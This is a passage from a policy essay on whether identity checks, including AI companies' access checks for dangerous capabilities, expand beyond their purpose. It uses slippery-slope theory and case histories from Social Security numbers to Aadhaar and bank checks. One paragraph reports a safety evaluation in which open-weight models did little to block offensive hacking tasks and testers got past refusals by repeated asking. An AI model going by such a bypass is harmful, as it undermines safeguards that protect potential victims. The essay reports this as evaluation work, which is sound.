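Volokh thinks slippery slopes are unlikely when people are well informed and have settled, orderly preferences. Suppose 30% of voters want no cameras, 40% want cameras without face recognition and 30% want cameras with it, and both outer groups prefer the middle option to the opposite extreme. The middle group can vote with the supporters of face recognition to install cameras, then with the opponents of cameras to block face recognition. A narrow identity check is just as stable if the people who wanted only that check still hold the deciding vote when someone proposes expanding it.

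The law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, argue against the related idea that emergency powers work like a ratchet, with governments gaining powers in each crisis and never fully giving them back. They object that the theory lacks a mechanism that would let powers rise but stop them from falling. It also requires people to consent to emergency measures without foreseeing what will follow, which they find implausible. They argue that long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than a series of emergencies does, and that believers in the ratchet overlook the growth of individual rights.

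Posner and Vermeule (2004) also doubt that a ratchet would necessarily be bad. In *Emergencies and Political Change*, a reply to a critic, they credit American emergencies with the emancipation of the slaves and social security. Some wider uses of an identity check might be improvements too, such as helping a locked-out user recover her account.

Volokh's camera example supplies part of the missing mechanism. Voters who opposed cameras because of the price have no reason to remove them once the town has paid, so the system can grow but not shrink. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay on whether terrorism weakens democracy, similarly suggests that the damage may come less from emergency powers than from the faster growth of the state and the effect on politics. It also notes that people often assert the causal link without robust theory or evidence. But sunk costs explain why a system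 survives only while it is cheap to run. A company that stores passports must protect them every year and faces liability if they leak, so it has a continuing reason to delete them.

The objection about long-term trends is harder to answer. If AI companies check more people in 2028 than in 2026, the reason may be that models have become more dangerous, and the companies might have introduced the wider check even if the narrow one had never existed. A useful standard is Vermeule's (2008) "rational legislature", which updates its view of a risk as the evidence warrants and grants powers accordingly. By that standard, growth alone proves little, and a critic has to show that the checks grew by more than the danger justified.

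### Customers who can go elsewhere

Unlike governments, which can compel people to register, AI companies may lose customers if they add new uses to an identity check. In the invented example above, the new use earned the company $0.4 million after costs. If it drove away customers worth $0.5 million, the company would do better not to add it. How many customers would leave depends on what they can get elsewhere.

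People can get quite a lot of AI capability without an identity check, because anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines without an account. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two of these models in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the better one, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. On tasks that both GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved reliably, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of six to seven months for a newer version, GLM-5.3, in October. The two groups used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

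Open models also do little to block misuse. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model that AISI tested, sometimes refused, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

An identity check therefore delays access to a capability. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. After some months, a person who refuses the check or can't pass it may be able to do the same work with a downloaded open model. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If open models take much longer to catch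 up, the check stays useful for longer.

Companies and governments could respond in opposite ways. A company that loses business to free models has a good reason to remove the check from older capabilities and keep it for the newest. This would reverse threshold drift, because the threshold would rise as the frontier advanced. A government might instead conclude that the check is in the wrong place. AISI notes that once people have downloaded a model, they can run it on private systems beyond monitoring, so officials who wanted to close this route would have to look further upstream, for example to the companies that rent out computing power. Proposals to identify those companies' customers already exist. As in Volokh's marijuana example, evasion of a mild rule would create support for a stricter one.

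Which response prevails probably depends on who decides. An AI company can loosen the checks on its own model but can't impose checks on somebody else's, while a government can do both. Companies acting alone therefore seem more likely to loosen old checks, and the risk of wider ones rises when legislators become involved.

### Why a list of expansions gives no rate

Histories of identification systems describe many expansions, but they don't show that most systems expand, because scholars and journalists choose which cases to write about. They are less likely to write about a register that did one job for ten years and then closed. Volokh recognized this gap and called for case studies of situations in which a slippery slope seemed plausible but no slippage occurred.

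If 20 of 100 identity systems expand, and researchers write about 15 of those but only 4 of the other 80, then 79% of the 19 studies will describe a system that expanded, when the true rate is 20%. Studies can also undercount expansion, because function creep is hard to notice and some systems that appear narrow may have expanded without anyone outside finding out.

To estimate how often identity checks expand, researchers would have to choose the systems before knowing the outcomes. They could list every identity check launched in a given year, record its stated purpose, and return at fixed intervals to see whether it had expanded in any of the six ways. They would also count systems that shrank or closed, and proposals for expansion that failed. They would need to account for age, because a year-old check has had little time to change.

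A rate would still not show that the first step caused the second. The most useful test of causation would compare companies that faced the same threat, some with an identity check already in place and some without. If both groups began screening customers in the same new way, the existing check made little difference. If only the companies with a check did so, and their budgets showed that the new use would not have justified the cost of a separate system, the cost argument would have real support.

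## How did general identity registers and retained records outgrow their mandates?

Historical cases can't supply that rate, because selection bias affects them too. But when governments extend a register, they leave statutes, orders and judgments that usually show who made each extension and on what authority.

### The US Social Security number

The US government created the Social Security number in 1936 to track workers' earnings so that it could calculate their pensions. *The Story of the Social Security Number* (2009), an article in the Social Security Administration's journal, calls this the number's "sole purpose". Many workers wanted to know what would happen to the details on the application form. The Social Security Board, which ran the scheme, promised to keep them confidential, and in June 1937 it made this promise its first regulation.

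Use of the Social Security number spread before anyone formally extended it. At first only people under 65 in covered jobs could get one, and the scheme excluded about 40% of the working population, including farm workers and domestic servants. But state unemployment offices soon identified workers by the number, and some employers preferred to hire people who already had one. After a few months the Social Security Board issued numbers to anyone who applied.

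The first formal extension came in 1943, when President Roosevelt ordered federal agencies to use the Social Security number whenever they set up a new system of permanent account numbers for individuals. The order, which appears in the Social Security Administration's *Executive Order 9397 Numbering System for Federal Accounts Relating to Individual Persons*, notes that some 70 million people already had a number. It cites "the interest of economy and orderly administration" and adds that agencies should avoid setting up additional systems unnecessarily. This is the same cost argument as in Volokh's street-camera example.

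Agencies were slow to follow the order, and most of the growth came after they adopted computers in the 1960s. These are some of the main steps:

| Year | Who decided | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1943 | President | Agencies must use the number in new systems of permanent personal accounts |
| 1961 | Civil Service Commission | The number identifies federal employees |
| 1970 | Congress | Banks and securities dealers must obtain it from all customers |
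| 1975 | Congress | People need one to qualify for federal benefits |
| 1976 | Congress | States may require it for taxes, state programmes and driver's licences |
| 1996 | Congress | It must go on many official records, including divorce decrees and death certificates |
| 1999 | Congress | Repeals the requirement to display it on some documents, such as driver's licences |
| 2008 | President | Its use in new federal numbering systems becomes optional |

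Use of the Social Security number expanded partly through small steps. In 1986 Congress required a number for every dependant over the age of five on a tax return. It lowered the age to two in 1988 and to one in 1990. Meanwhile, federal law placed few limits on when businesses could ask customers for the number.

In 1971, a task force inside the Social Security Administration advised against promoting the Social Security number as an identifier, and in 1973 a government report concluded that it was unsuitable as a national identifier. Congress kept adding uses for the number despite these warnings.

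The promise of confidentiality did little to prevent this, because it protected the information in the Board's files but not the number itself. Other organisations could build their own files around the number without opening the Board's. Even now, an outside body that uses the Administration's verification services generally learns only whether the details it submitted match and whether the holder has died. An agency can therefore keep its own records fairly private while other organisations use the identifier it issued to link theirs.

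In 1936, however, the Census Bureau declined to help the Board register workers. It cited legal limits on sharing its information and its promise to the public to use census answers only for statistics.

### British wartime registration

Parliament passed Britain's National Registration Act in September 1939, days after the war began. In *Identity cards in Britain*, the historian Jon Agar lists the Act's three purposes as national service, national security and food rationing. Statewatch's *Identity cards in the UK* lists just seven items in each register entry, including name, age, occupation, address and marital status.

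The link to rationing was deliberate. An earlier register, set up in 1915, had failed because it had only one use. The War Cabinet wanted to know how many men were available to fight, and lost interest once it had a figure of 1,413,900 for England and Wales. People lost their cards or left them in drawers. Sylvanus Vivian, the official who designed the second system, argued in 1934 that a card without enough value of its own had to draw "a parasitic vitality" from established institutions. People therefore had to show their identity card to renew their ration book. The designers wanted the register to become part of daily life, which makes its later spread less surprising.

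Eleven years later, Agar found, 39 government agencies were using the records. People needed the card to open a Post Office savings account or collect a parcel, and officials used the register to check pension claims. In theory, exceptional disclosures had to concern serious crime or national security, but officials often granted requests about lesser matters. Civil servants decided on each new user without a parliamentary vote, and Britain had no data protection law to restrain them.

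The 1939 Act already let a uniformed constable demand anyone's identity card, so the police hardly needed an extension. In 1950 Constable Muckle stopped Harry Willcock in his car on suspicion of speeding and asked for his card. Willcock refused, and argued in court that the emergency behind the Act was over. According to *Clarence Henry Willcock v Muckle*, a summary of the 1951 judgment, the constable was following standing orders to ask every person he stopped for their card.

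Willcock lost because the Act was to remain in force until an Order in Council, a formal order by the government in the king's name, declared that the emergency had ended, and the government had issued none. He received an absolute discharge (a conviction without punishment), which the summary attributes to the magistrates and Agar attributes to the appeal court. The Lord Chief Justice, Lord Goddard, nevertheless called it "wholly unreasonable" to demand cards from "all and sundry". He said that Parliament had passed the Act for security, and that using it this way made people resent the police.

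The government could have ended the scheme whenever it chose. In a House of Lords debate that July (Hansard, 1951), the Marquess of Reading pointed out that another emergency law from 1939 had an identical ending clause, which the government had used in October 1950. Ministers therefore treated the emergency as over only for the powers they no longer wanted.

Reading also described two recent uses of the cards. The Metropolitan Police had used them to build an index of motorists' past offences, which the commissioner shut down after criticism from a senior figure. The Ministry of Health had asked doctors to send lists of their patients with identity card numbers, to create a central register for the National Health Service. Reading asked how the country could ever abolish the cards if a permanent health service depended on them.

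The reaction to the case, the gradual end of rationing and the change of government after the Conservatives won the October 1951 election all weakened the scheme. A written answer in the Commons Hansard (1951) reports that the Metropolitan Police, reacting to the case, told officers to demand cards only when absolutely necessary, such as when they suspected a serious crime or desertion. The Lords passed Reading's motion against the cards, and Liberal Democrat History Group's *Harry Willcock* (2014) describes how Willcock launched a campaign by destroying his own card in front of press photographers. *National Registration Act 1939*, a web page about the law, dates the end of the requirement to carry a card to 21 February 1952 and the repeal to 22 May.

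Civil servants who reviewed the register after the case estimated that it cost £800,000 a year and saved only £522,000 to £722,000. They argued for keeping it mainly because rebuilding it in another war would cost £1 million. Each extra use had been cheap to add, but the combined gains to 39 agencies did not cover the running costs. Even so, Agar thinks the end of rationing alone would probably not have ended the scheme, since the health service could have replaced rationing as the reason to keep it. The health service did keep the wartime numbers after the scheme was abolished.

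### Eurodac

Eurodac, the European Union's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, expanded almost entirely through published legislation. Regulation 2725/2000 created it to help determine which country was responsible for an asylum claim, usually by showing where else the person had applied or crossed the border. It began operating in 2003 and covered people aged 14 and over.

The European Commission proposed giving police access to Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints, in 2009, left the idea out of a new draft in 2010, and brought it back in 2012. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, objected that data should not be used for a new purpose just because it had already been collected. The European Parliament and the member states' governments nonetheless approved police access in Regulation 603/2013. From July 2015, national police forces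 and Europol could compare fingerprints with the database when investigating terrorism or other serious crimes. They first had to check other databases and needed reasonable grounds to think that the comparison would help. The same regulation cut the storage period for data on people caught crossing the border irregularly from two years to 18 months.

Regulation 2024/1358, which applies from 12 June 2026, lowers the minimum age for collecting biometrics in the Eurodac database to six and adds facial images, names and identity document details. It also extends storage of irregular border crossers' data to five years. Controlling irregular immigration is now one of the database's stated purposes.

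Eurodac grew a great deal, but it is a weak example of function creep as Koops defines it, because legislators openly acknowledged and debated the new functions, and critics had something definite to oppose. But the people whose fingerprints are in the database had little say in either decision, since most can't vote in the EU and refusing to give fingerprints can jeopardise an asylum claim.

### Aadhaar after the 2018 judgment

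India's Aadhaar is a 12-digit number linked to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. The government set up the issuing authority by executive notification in January 2009, chiefly to deliver welfare to the right people. Parliament did not pass an Aadhaar Act until March 2016, when roughly a billion people had already enrolled. The government introduced the legislation as a money bill, which the upper house can't block. Section 57 of the Act let companies use the number to establish someone's identity under a law or a contract.

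In 2017 the number became hard to avoid. Parliament required it for income tax returns. The government amended its money-laundering rules to require it for bank accounts. The telecommunications department, citing a Supreme Court order, told phone companies to re-verify their customers with it. In April 2018 judges of that court said they had never ordered this.

India's Supreme Court ruled on the whole Aadhaar system on 26 September 2018, in *K.S. Puttaswamy v Union of India*. By four votes to one, it upheld the use of Aadhaar for welfare and tax. It struck down the requirements to link Aadhaar to bank accounts and phone numbers, along with the part of section 57 that allowed private companies to check identities on the basis of a contract. It also cut how long the authority running Aadhaar could keep records of identity checks, from five years to six months.

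The ban on private use did not last long. In March 2019 the government issued an ordinance that let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed, and in July Parliament replaced it with an Act that did the same. New rules in January 2025 let other private firms apply for government approval to use Aadhaar for services in the public interest.

The government can fairly say that it obeyed the judgment, because the court had objected to private use without a proper legal basis and Parliament then supplied one. The compulsory link to bank accounts and phone numbers did not return. But the judgment kept banks and phone companies out for only about five months, and the 2025 rules allow many other kinds of business to use the system. After a court strikes down an extension, the legislature can still try again in a different form.

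### Older powers in Australia and Singapore

A legislature can also write a narrow list of users into a new law and leave another route open in an old one. In 2015 Australia required phone and internet companies to keep data for two years about customers' communications, such as who contacted whom and when. George Brandis, then attorney-general, had said the scheme was for only the most serious crimes. The Act cut the number of agencies that could request the data under the main interception law from about 80 to about 20.

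But section 280 of the Telecommunications Act 1997 already allowed companies to disclose data when another law required or authorised it. Bodies missing from the 2015 Act's short list of agencies could therefore use their own general powers to demand information, without any amendment to that Act. The Communications Alliance, an industry group, told a parliamentary inquiry that dozens of them had done so, including local councils. In October 2020 the inquiry's committee recommended closing this route.

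When Singapore's government launched TraceTogether in March 2020, it said it would use the data only to trace Covid-19 contacts. The system recorded which users' phones or tokens had been near each other. On 4 January 2021 a minister told Parliament that police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code, which let them order people to hand over information for an investigation. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of the programme, admitted the next day that he had not thought of that law when he gave his earlier assurance. The police had already used the power once, in a murder case.

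More than four million people had joined by then, and many were angry. Within a month, on 2 February, the government responded with a law that limited police access to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and rape. The law also confirmed that police could use the data, which the government had originally ruled out. Australia, by contrast, had made it a crime in 2020 for police to use data from its own app, COVIDSafe. In May 2021 the system became compulsory for entering many public places. The government shut it down in February 2023 and deleted the data, apart from what police had obtained for the murder case.

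### US tax and health records in immigration enforcement

Since 2025, US immigration authorities have sought addresses from the large sets of federal records held by the tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. In both cases the government changed how it used existing records without asking Congress for a new law.

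Congress restricted the sharing of tax records after the Watergate scandal revealed that President Nixon's administration had abused them. An exception lets the IRS give some information to officials investigating non-tax crimes. In 2025 the IRS agreed to use this exception to send addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Parker Tax Publishing, organisations that sued argued that the IRS had changed its interpretation of the law without adequate explanation. They said the exception did not cover requests for an address alone.

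The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE sent the IRS a file of about 1.28 million people and asked for their last known addresses. The law requires the requesting agency to supply the taxpayer's address, presumably to limit requests to people it has already identified. But the IRS accepted any five- or nine-digit number in the address field in place of a postcode. It released 47,289 addresses, 90.3% of which it found by matching names and taxpayer identification numbers. Taxpayer identification numbers include Social Security numbers, which were created to calculate pensions but here helped ICE locate people it might deport.

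In February 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to block the agreement, because the text of the law permits the IRS to release an address after a proper request. But on 8 September it upheld an order against the way the IRS had carried it out. *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules* (Raymond, 2026) reports that Judge Cornelia Pillard criticised a procedure that "automates the review of millions of records" without checking each request. When the government complained that the ruling hindered law enforcement, she replied that this was "a gripe with Congress, not the court".

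A judge in Massachusetts has separately barred ICE from using the addresses it already holds. The government appealed, and Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing* reports that at a hearing on 7 October the appeal judges suggested the government's reading could expose nearly anyone's tax records. So the tax litigation to date leaves room for sharing addresses in response to individual requests that meet the law's conditions, but not for the bulk procedure of 2025.

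Medicaid's protection was weaker from the start, because it depended largely on policy. *Basic Medicaid data can be shared with ICE* (2026), a news report, says the agency running the programme had long refused to share patients' data with ICE, and ICE's own policy since at least 2013 had been not to use the data for immigration enforcement. The sharing began in June 2025. The National Health Law Program (2026), an advocacy group that has sued over the sharing, says the health agencies "abruptly changed course".

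More than 20 states also sued. In December 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria allowed ICE to receive basic details, such as home addresses and birth dates, about immigrants in those states who lacked lawful status. He blocked the rest because he found the new policies "totally unclear" about what else the government would share and why. NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) describes what happened next:

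- In January, Medicaid officials sent ICE a file with data on millions of people, including some who were in the country legally.
- ICE passed the file to Palantir, which runs an app that shows agents the addresses of people they may deport.
- In late May, Chhabria temporarily halted the sharing.
- In July, the government admitted that Medicaid officials had sent ICE the same file again by mistake. ICE deleted it, then found that half a dozen users still had copies of the January version.

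Palantir says it has purged the data, but an ICE official told the court that it was technically difficult to promise that the agency had found every version of the file. A court can suspend a power, but copies of a file may survive an order to delete it.

The limits on ICE's use of Medicaid data remain unsettled. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reports that Chhabria ordered 22 states and the government to agree on the scope of his injunction, partly because he was unsure how it applied to people who had arrived as children and had temporary protection from deportation. By contrast, a federal judge in New York let the health department proceed with a plan to share aid recipients' data with other agencies because the nonprofits that sued had not shown irreparable harm, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

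### Which extensions were open, and which were not

The seven cases expanded in different ways. "No clear change" means that no major expansion of that kind stands out in the history above.

| Case | More people | More uses | More data | More recipients | Longer retention | Heavier consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security number | From covered workers to nearly all residents | Tax, banking, benefits, licences | Proof of age, identity and citizenship from the 1970s | Agencies and businesses using the number | No clear change | No number, no federal benefits |
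| British register | Universal from the start | From three to dozens | Police index of motorists, later closed | 39 agencies | Kept nearly seven years after the war | No clear change |
| Eurodac | Children from six; more groups of migrants | Policing, then migration control | Faces, names, documents | Police and Europol | Two years, then 18 months, then five years for irregular crossers | A match can aid a prosecution |
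| Aadhaar | About a billion before the Act | Tax, banking, phones | No clear change | Private firms | Cut by the court for records of checks | Needed to file tax returns |
| Australian retained data | Universal from the start | Matters outside serious crime | No clear change | Dozens of unlisted bodies | Fixed at two years | No clear change |
| TraceTogether | Compulsory for many places from 2021 | Criminal investigations | No clear change | Police | Deleted in 2023, except in one case | Refusal could mean no entry |
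| US tax and Medicaid data | No clear change | Immigration enforcement | No clear change | ICE and Palantir | Copies survived deletion | Deportation |

Every system gained new uses and new recipients, which is unsurprising because most of them are famous examples of function creep. Retention periods varied much more. The EU shortened them and later lengthened them, India's Supreme Court shortened them, and Singapore deleted nearly all its data.

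Legislatures openly approved all of Eurodac's extensions, most of the major ones for the Social Security number since 1970, and Aadhaar's use for tax and its renewed use by banks. The other extensions mostly relied on executive decisions, older powers or new readings of existing law. Police and immigration authorities often gained access through these routes, probably because investigators already have broad powers to demand information. To prevent such access, the creators of a new register have to exclude those powers explicitly. Singapore's ministers noticed this only after making their promise.

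Open legislation gives opponents a chance to object, but it can also make an extension harder to undo. When police access to TraceTogether data, previously hidden, became public, it caused an outcry and a new law within a month. The Social Security number grew through dozens of public measures over half a century. Each was too small or too useful to provoke a comparable reaction, and Congress later reversed only a few. It is the clearest example here of a system that nobody decided to build. If someone had proposed a universal identifier for tax, banking, welfare and school lunches in 1936, the public could at least have debated it.

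### How far the comparison carries

Most of these systems were compulsory, nearly universal and run by governments. The AI checks are selective and privately run, and a person who objects to them can usually do without the capability. Their limited coverage removes one of the main reasons the older systems grew. The Social Security number became useful to banks and schools because almost everyone had one. A list of a few thousand approved security researchers can't serve as a national identifier and would be of little use to a benefits office.

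Private ownership offers less protection than it might seem to. Phone and internet companies held Australia's retained data, but public bodies obtained it under laws that predated the retention scheme. TraceTogether is probably the closest parallel in another respect, because it began as a voluntary system with one purpose and an official promise. That promise failed because an existing power applied to the data.

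A selective list can also be more revealing than a universal one. In the British cost review, an unnamed civil servant considered what would happen if the country "went communist or fascist", and took some comfort in how little the register recorded. It could help the authorities find a particular person, but it could not pick out Jews, priests or members of a political party. It could identify only foreigners, people of a certain age and sex, and people with a certain occupation. An AI company's list of approved users identifies people by occupation by design, since everyone on it has said that they do security work, and many have supplied evidence that they are good at it.

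## Do checks tied to one dangerous product or service spread less?

Checks such as the US federal check on gun buyers and the FBI clearance to handle anthrax resemble the AI programmes more closely than a national identity number does. They apply only to people who ask for one risky thing, and a refusal changes little else in a person's life.

Five American systems are each tied to one dangerous product or service, though to different degrees. Gun checks, cold-medicine logs and pathogen vetting each cover one kind of product, while prescription monitoring covers a whole class of medicines. Bank checks cover a service that most adults can hardly do without, so they most resemble the general registers.

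### Firearm background checks

The Brady Act of 1993 made licensed dealers check buyers against records of people who may not own guns, such as convicted felons. The FBI has run the permanent system for these checks since November 1998. NTD's *Gun Background Checks on Black Friday at Record Low*, citing the FBI, reports more than 500 million checks and over two million denials, or about one in 250.

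The same Act bars federal agencies from using the system to build a register of guns or gun owners, and requires the FBI to destroy its records of approved sales, apart from an identifying number and a date. The Act set no deadline, so the FBI at first kept the records for up to six months to audit the system. The National Rifle Association sued over this and lost in 2000. The Justice Department shortened the period to 90 days in 2001, and since 2004 Congress has required destruction within 24 hours.

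Prompt deletion makes it harder to recover guns from buyers the FBI approved by mistake, because the FBI needs the record to find out who has the gun. Congressional auditors studied six months under the 90-day rule and counted 235 attempts to get guns back from such buyers. Destroying the records the next day would have prevented 228 of those attempts.

The limits held even after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The FBI wanted to know whether any of the people detained in its investigation had bought guns, but the Justice Department refused to let it search the records, saying the law did not allow that use.

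The system has still acquired some new uses. States run the check on people who apply to carry concealed weapons, and some repeat it for existing permit holders. Industry figures in SGB Online, a trade publication, put the December 2025 total at 2.22 million checks, or 1.59 million without these permit checks, so about 29% concerned permits. In 2022 Congress let dealers check their own employees, added a search of juvenile records for buyers under 21, and required the FBI to tell local authorities about denials. All these uses concern who may have or handle a gun, and Congress approved the 2022 changes openly.

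The number of checks also falls in some years. Beautiful Public Data's *U.S. Firearm Background Checks Declined for Fifth Straight Year in 2025* reports 25.05 million checks in 2025, 36% below the 2020 record of 39.3 million.

The main disputes over compliance concern a different set of records, the sales forms that dealers keep themselves. Dealers that go out of business must send these forms to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. By 2021 the bureau held more than 900 million of these records, mostly as scanned images. It says its staff can't search them by buyer's name, but gun-rights groups see the beginnings of a register. In 2016 congressional auditors examined four of the bureau's data systems. They found that the bureau had used one to consolidate dealers' records, which was banned, and had kept some buyers' names in another past its own deadline.

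The federal ban also leaves states free to keep records under their own laws. California keeps records of gun sales, which it needs in order to find owners who have since lost the right to have a gun. It does this by comparing the records with new convictions and court orders. Supporters consider this an obvious safety measure, while opponents consider it proof that registers exist to help the state take guns away.

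### Pseudoephedrine logs

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in many cold medicines and an ingredient in methamphetamine. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006) summarizes the law, which was enacted in March 2006. Shops must keep the medicine out of customers' reach, ask for photo ID, and record most sales in a logbook that they keep for at least two years. A customer may buy up to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. The Act restricts use of the log to enforcing drug law and recalling unsafe products.

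Paper logs could not stop someone from visiting five pharmacies in an afternoon. Manufacturers therefore paid for an electronic exchange that compares purchases across shops, and many states required pharmacies to use it. The credit bureau Equifax now runs the software. Equifax claims in *MethCheck* that the system covers 90% of US sales and more than 42,000 stores, and has blocked over 24 million sales since 2009. Separate pharmacy logs have become something close to a national database, although its purpose is the same.

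The manufacturers had a commercial reason to pay, since the main alternative, requiring a prescription as Oregon and Mississippi did, would have reduced their sales. In 2013 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that meth lab incidents had fallen in both states after the change. Electronic tracking had not led to a similar fall elsewhere, partly because organisers could pay many people to each buy a legal amount.

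Buyers now face heavier consequences. Oklahoma, for example, bars people with methamphetamine convictions from buying the medicine. In 2009 police in Indiana arrested a grandmother who had bought two boxes for relatives within a week, which put her over the state's limit. But public accounts of the log's first 20 years describe almost no uses other than drug enforcement.

### Vetting for dangerous pathogens

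After someone mailed anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress tightened control of the most dangerous germs and toxins. A 2002 law forbids laboratories to give anyone access to them without government approval, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Inspection of the FBI's Security Risk Assessment Program* (2005). The FBI checks each person against a fixed list of grounds for restricting access, including a felony conviction, unlawful drug use and citizenship of a country that the US lists as a sponsor of terrorism. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* (2013) traces the list to the Patriot Act of 2001.

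This is the smallest of the five systems. The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs it, reported 8,599 active assessments and 17 denials in 2023, and 8,902 and 18 in 2024.

The check has become more intrusive for some of these people. In 2008 the FBI concluded that an army scientist with authorised access had sent the anthrax letters. The government then created a top tier of biological agents in 2012, and laboratories must now assess the suitability of staff who handle them and keep monitoring them afterwards. The government also shortened each approval from five years to three. The list of agents can shrink, though. The law requires a review every two years, and officials have removed some agents as well as adding others.

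The application form allows officials to share the records with federal, state, local, foreign and international bodies that investigate or prosecute crimes, so strict confidentiality does not explain why the records have stayed with their original purpose. But a list of some 9,000 laboratory workers is of little use to a tax office or a bank. Congress let a comparable scheme for chemical plants lapse in 2023, too early for it to provide much more evidence.

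### Prescription monitoring

Prescription monitoring programmes record who prescribes, dispenses and receives controlled drugs such as opioids and sedatives. California started one on paper in 1939, under its narcotics bureau. The Congressional Research Service's *Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs* reported programmes in all 50 states by February 2018, although Missouri's was run at county level. Their aims include helping patients into treatment, tracking trends in drug use and educating people about drug abuse, as well as catching those who divert drugs for sale. Each state decides which drugs to cover and who may see the data.

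State rules on police access to prescription records differ greatly. Minnesota requires a search warrant, according to the Minnesota Prescription Monitoring Program's *Resources for Law Enforcement PMP Requestors*. Utah has required one only since 2015. In 2013, a Utah detective investigating the theft of drugs from ambulances searched the prescription records of 480 fire-service employees without a warrant. Prosecutors charged two of them with prescription offences unrelated to the theft and later dropped the charges.

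These state limits offer little protection against the DEA, a federal agency that can demand records with an administrative subpoena. Such a subpoena needs no court approval, and most courts will enforce it if the information "touches a matter under investigation", according to the law firm Phelps Dunbar. Oregon required a court order, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2017 that federal drug law overrides that requirement, according to *Extent of State's Ability to Regulate Information Disclosures* (2018). New Hampshire also resisted and lost on appeal in 2022. A civil liberties group supported the state and made its case in the ACLU's *The Government Needs to Get a Warrant*.

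Within health care, the databases are now also used to score patients. Many states give doctors and pharmacists NarxCare, software that converts a patient's record into scores from 0 to 999 for narcotics, sedatives and stimulants, plus a score for overdose risk. The scores are based on factors such as the number of prescribers and overlapping prescriptions. Pharmacists who used to look up what a patient had received now also see an estimate of the patient's risk, and may turn the patient away because of it. A high score can result from a complicated illness, or from medication for a sick pet, because vets prescribe controlled drugs under the owner's name.

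Some states' prescription databases now include drugs that are not controlled substances under federal law. Nebraska's has covered nearly all dispensed prescriptions since 2018, and several states have added gabapentin, a drug for seizures and nerve pain. Utah's database also includes reports of overdoses and convictions for impaired driving. But Nebraska, which collected the most data about its patients, was among the states least willing to share it with investigators, because its statute made no provision for police access.

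### Bank customer checks

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, mainly because it worried about tax evaders and criminals hiding money in foreign accounts. It wanted records that would be useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations. That purpose was broad enough to cover most of the law's later uses.

| Year | Who decided | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Treasury | Banks must report cash transactions over $10,000 |
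| 1986 | Congress | Money laundering becomes a federal crime, and so does splitting deposits to avoid a report |
| 1992 | Congress | The Treasury may require reports of suspicious activity |
| 2001 | Congress | Terrorism joins the purposes; banks must verify customers' identities and compare them with terrorist lists |
| 2016 | Treasury | Banks must identify the people who own or control business customers |
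| 2026 | President | The Treasury must propose rules that let banks ask about immigration status where relevant to risk |

Banks also screen customers against sanctions lists. They must keep identifying information for five years after an account closes, and they may not tell a customer that they have reported her as suspicious.

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) shows how large the system has become. The Treasury's financial crimes unit received 21.5 million cash reports and 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year. Staff at 464 agencies can search the database directly, and some federal agencies also search copies on their own systems. Together, these searches totaled 63.9 million. The original use also continues. IRS criminal investigators searched the reports in 94% of their cases, and two-thirds of the investigations they opened concerned tax.

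Immigration is the latest concern added to banks' customer checks. The White House's *Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System* (2026), an executive order from May, argues that lending to people who may face deportation is a credit risk, and directs the Treasury to warn banks about customers who open accounts with an individual taxpayer number but lack verified lawful status. ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026) reports that in June the Treasury added signs historically tied to immigration status to the reasons banks may share information with each other. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this "does not ask banks to become immigration officers".

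The banks did stop part of the plan. *Trump executive order to stop short of requiring banks to collect citizenship* (Mueller, 2026) reports that earlier proposals would have made banks collect proof of citizenship, which angered the industry. Independent Banker's *Executive order avoids citizenship collection requirements* (2026), from the community bankers' trade group, confirms that the final order left out the language the group had opposed. In November FinCEN proposed a rule to carry out the order. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) links one of the rule's changes to immigration status. Under another change, banks would no longer have to identify a business's owners each time it opened an account, as Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) explains.

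The government retreated more clearly the same month. Since 2020 it had been considering a plan to lower the threshold for keeping and passing on details of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* (2026) reports that the agencies have dropped the plan. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* adds that it would also have extended the requirements to cryptocurrency.

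### What inflation did to the $10,000 line

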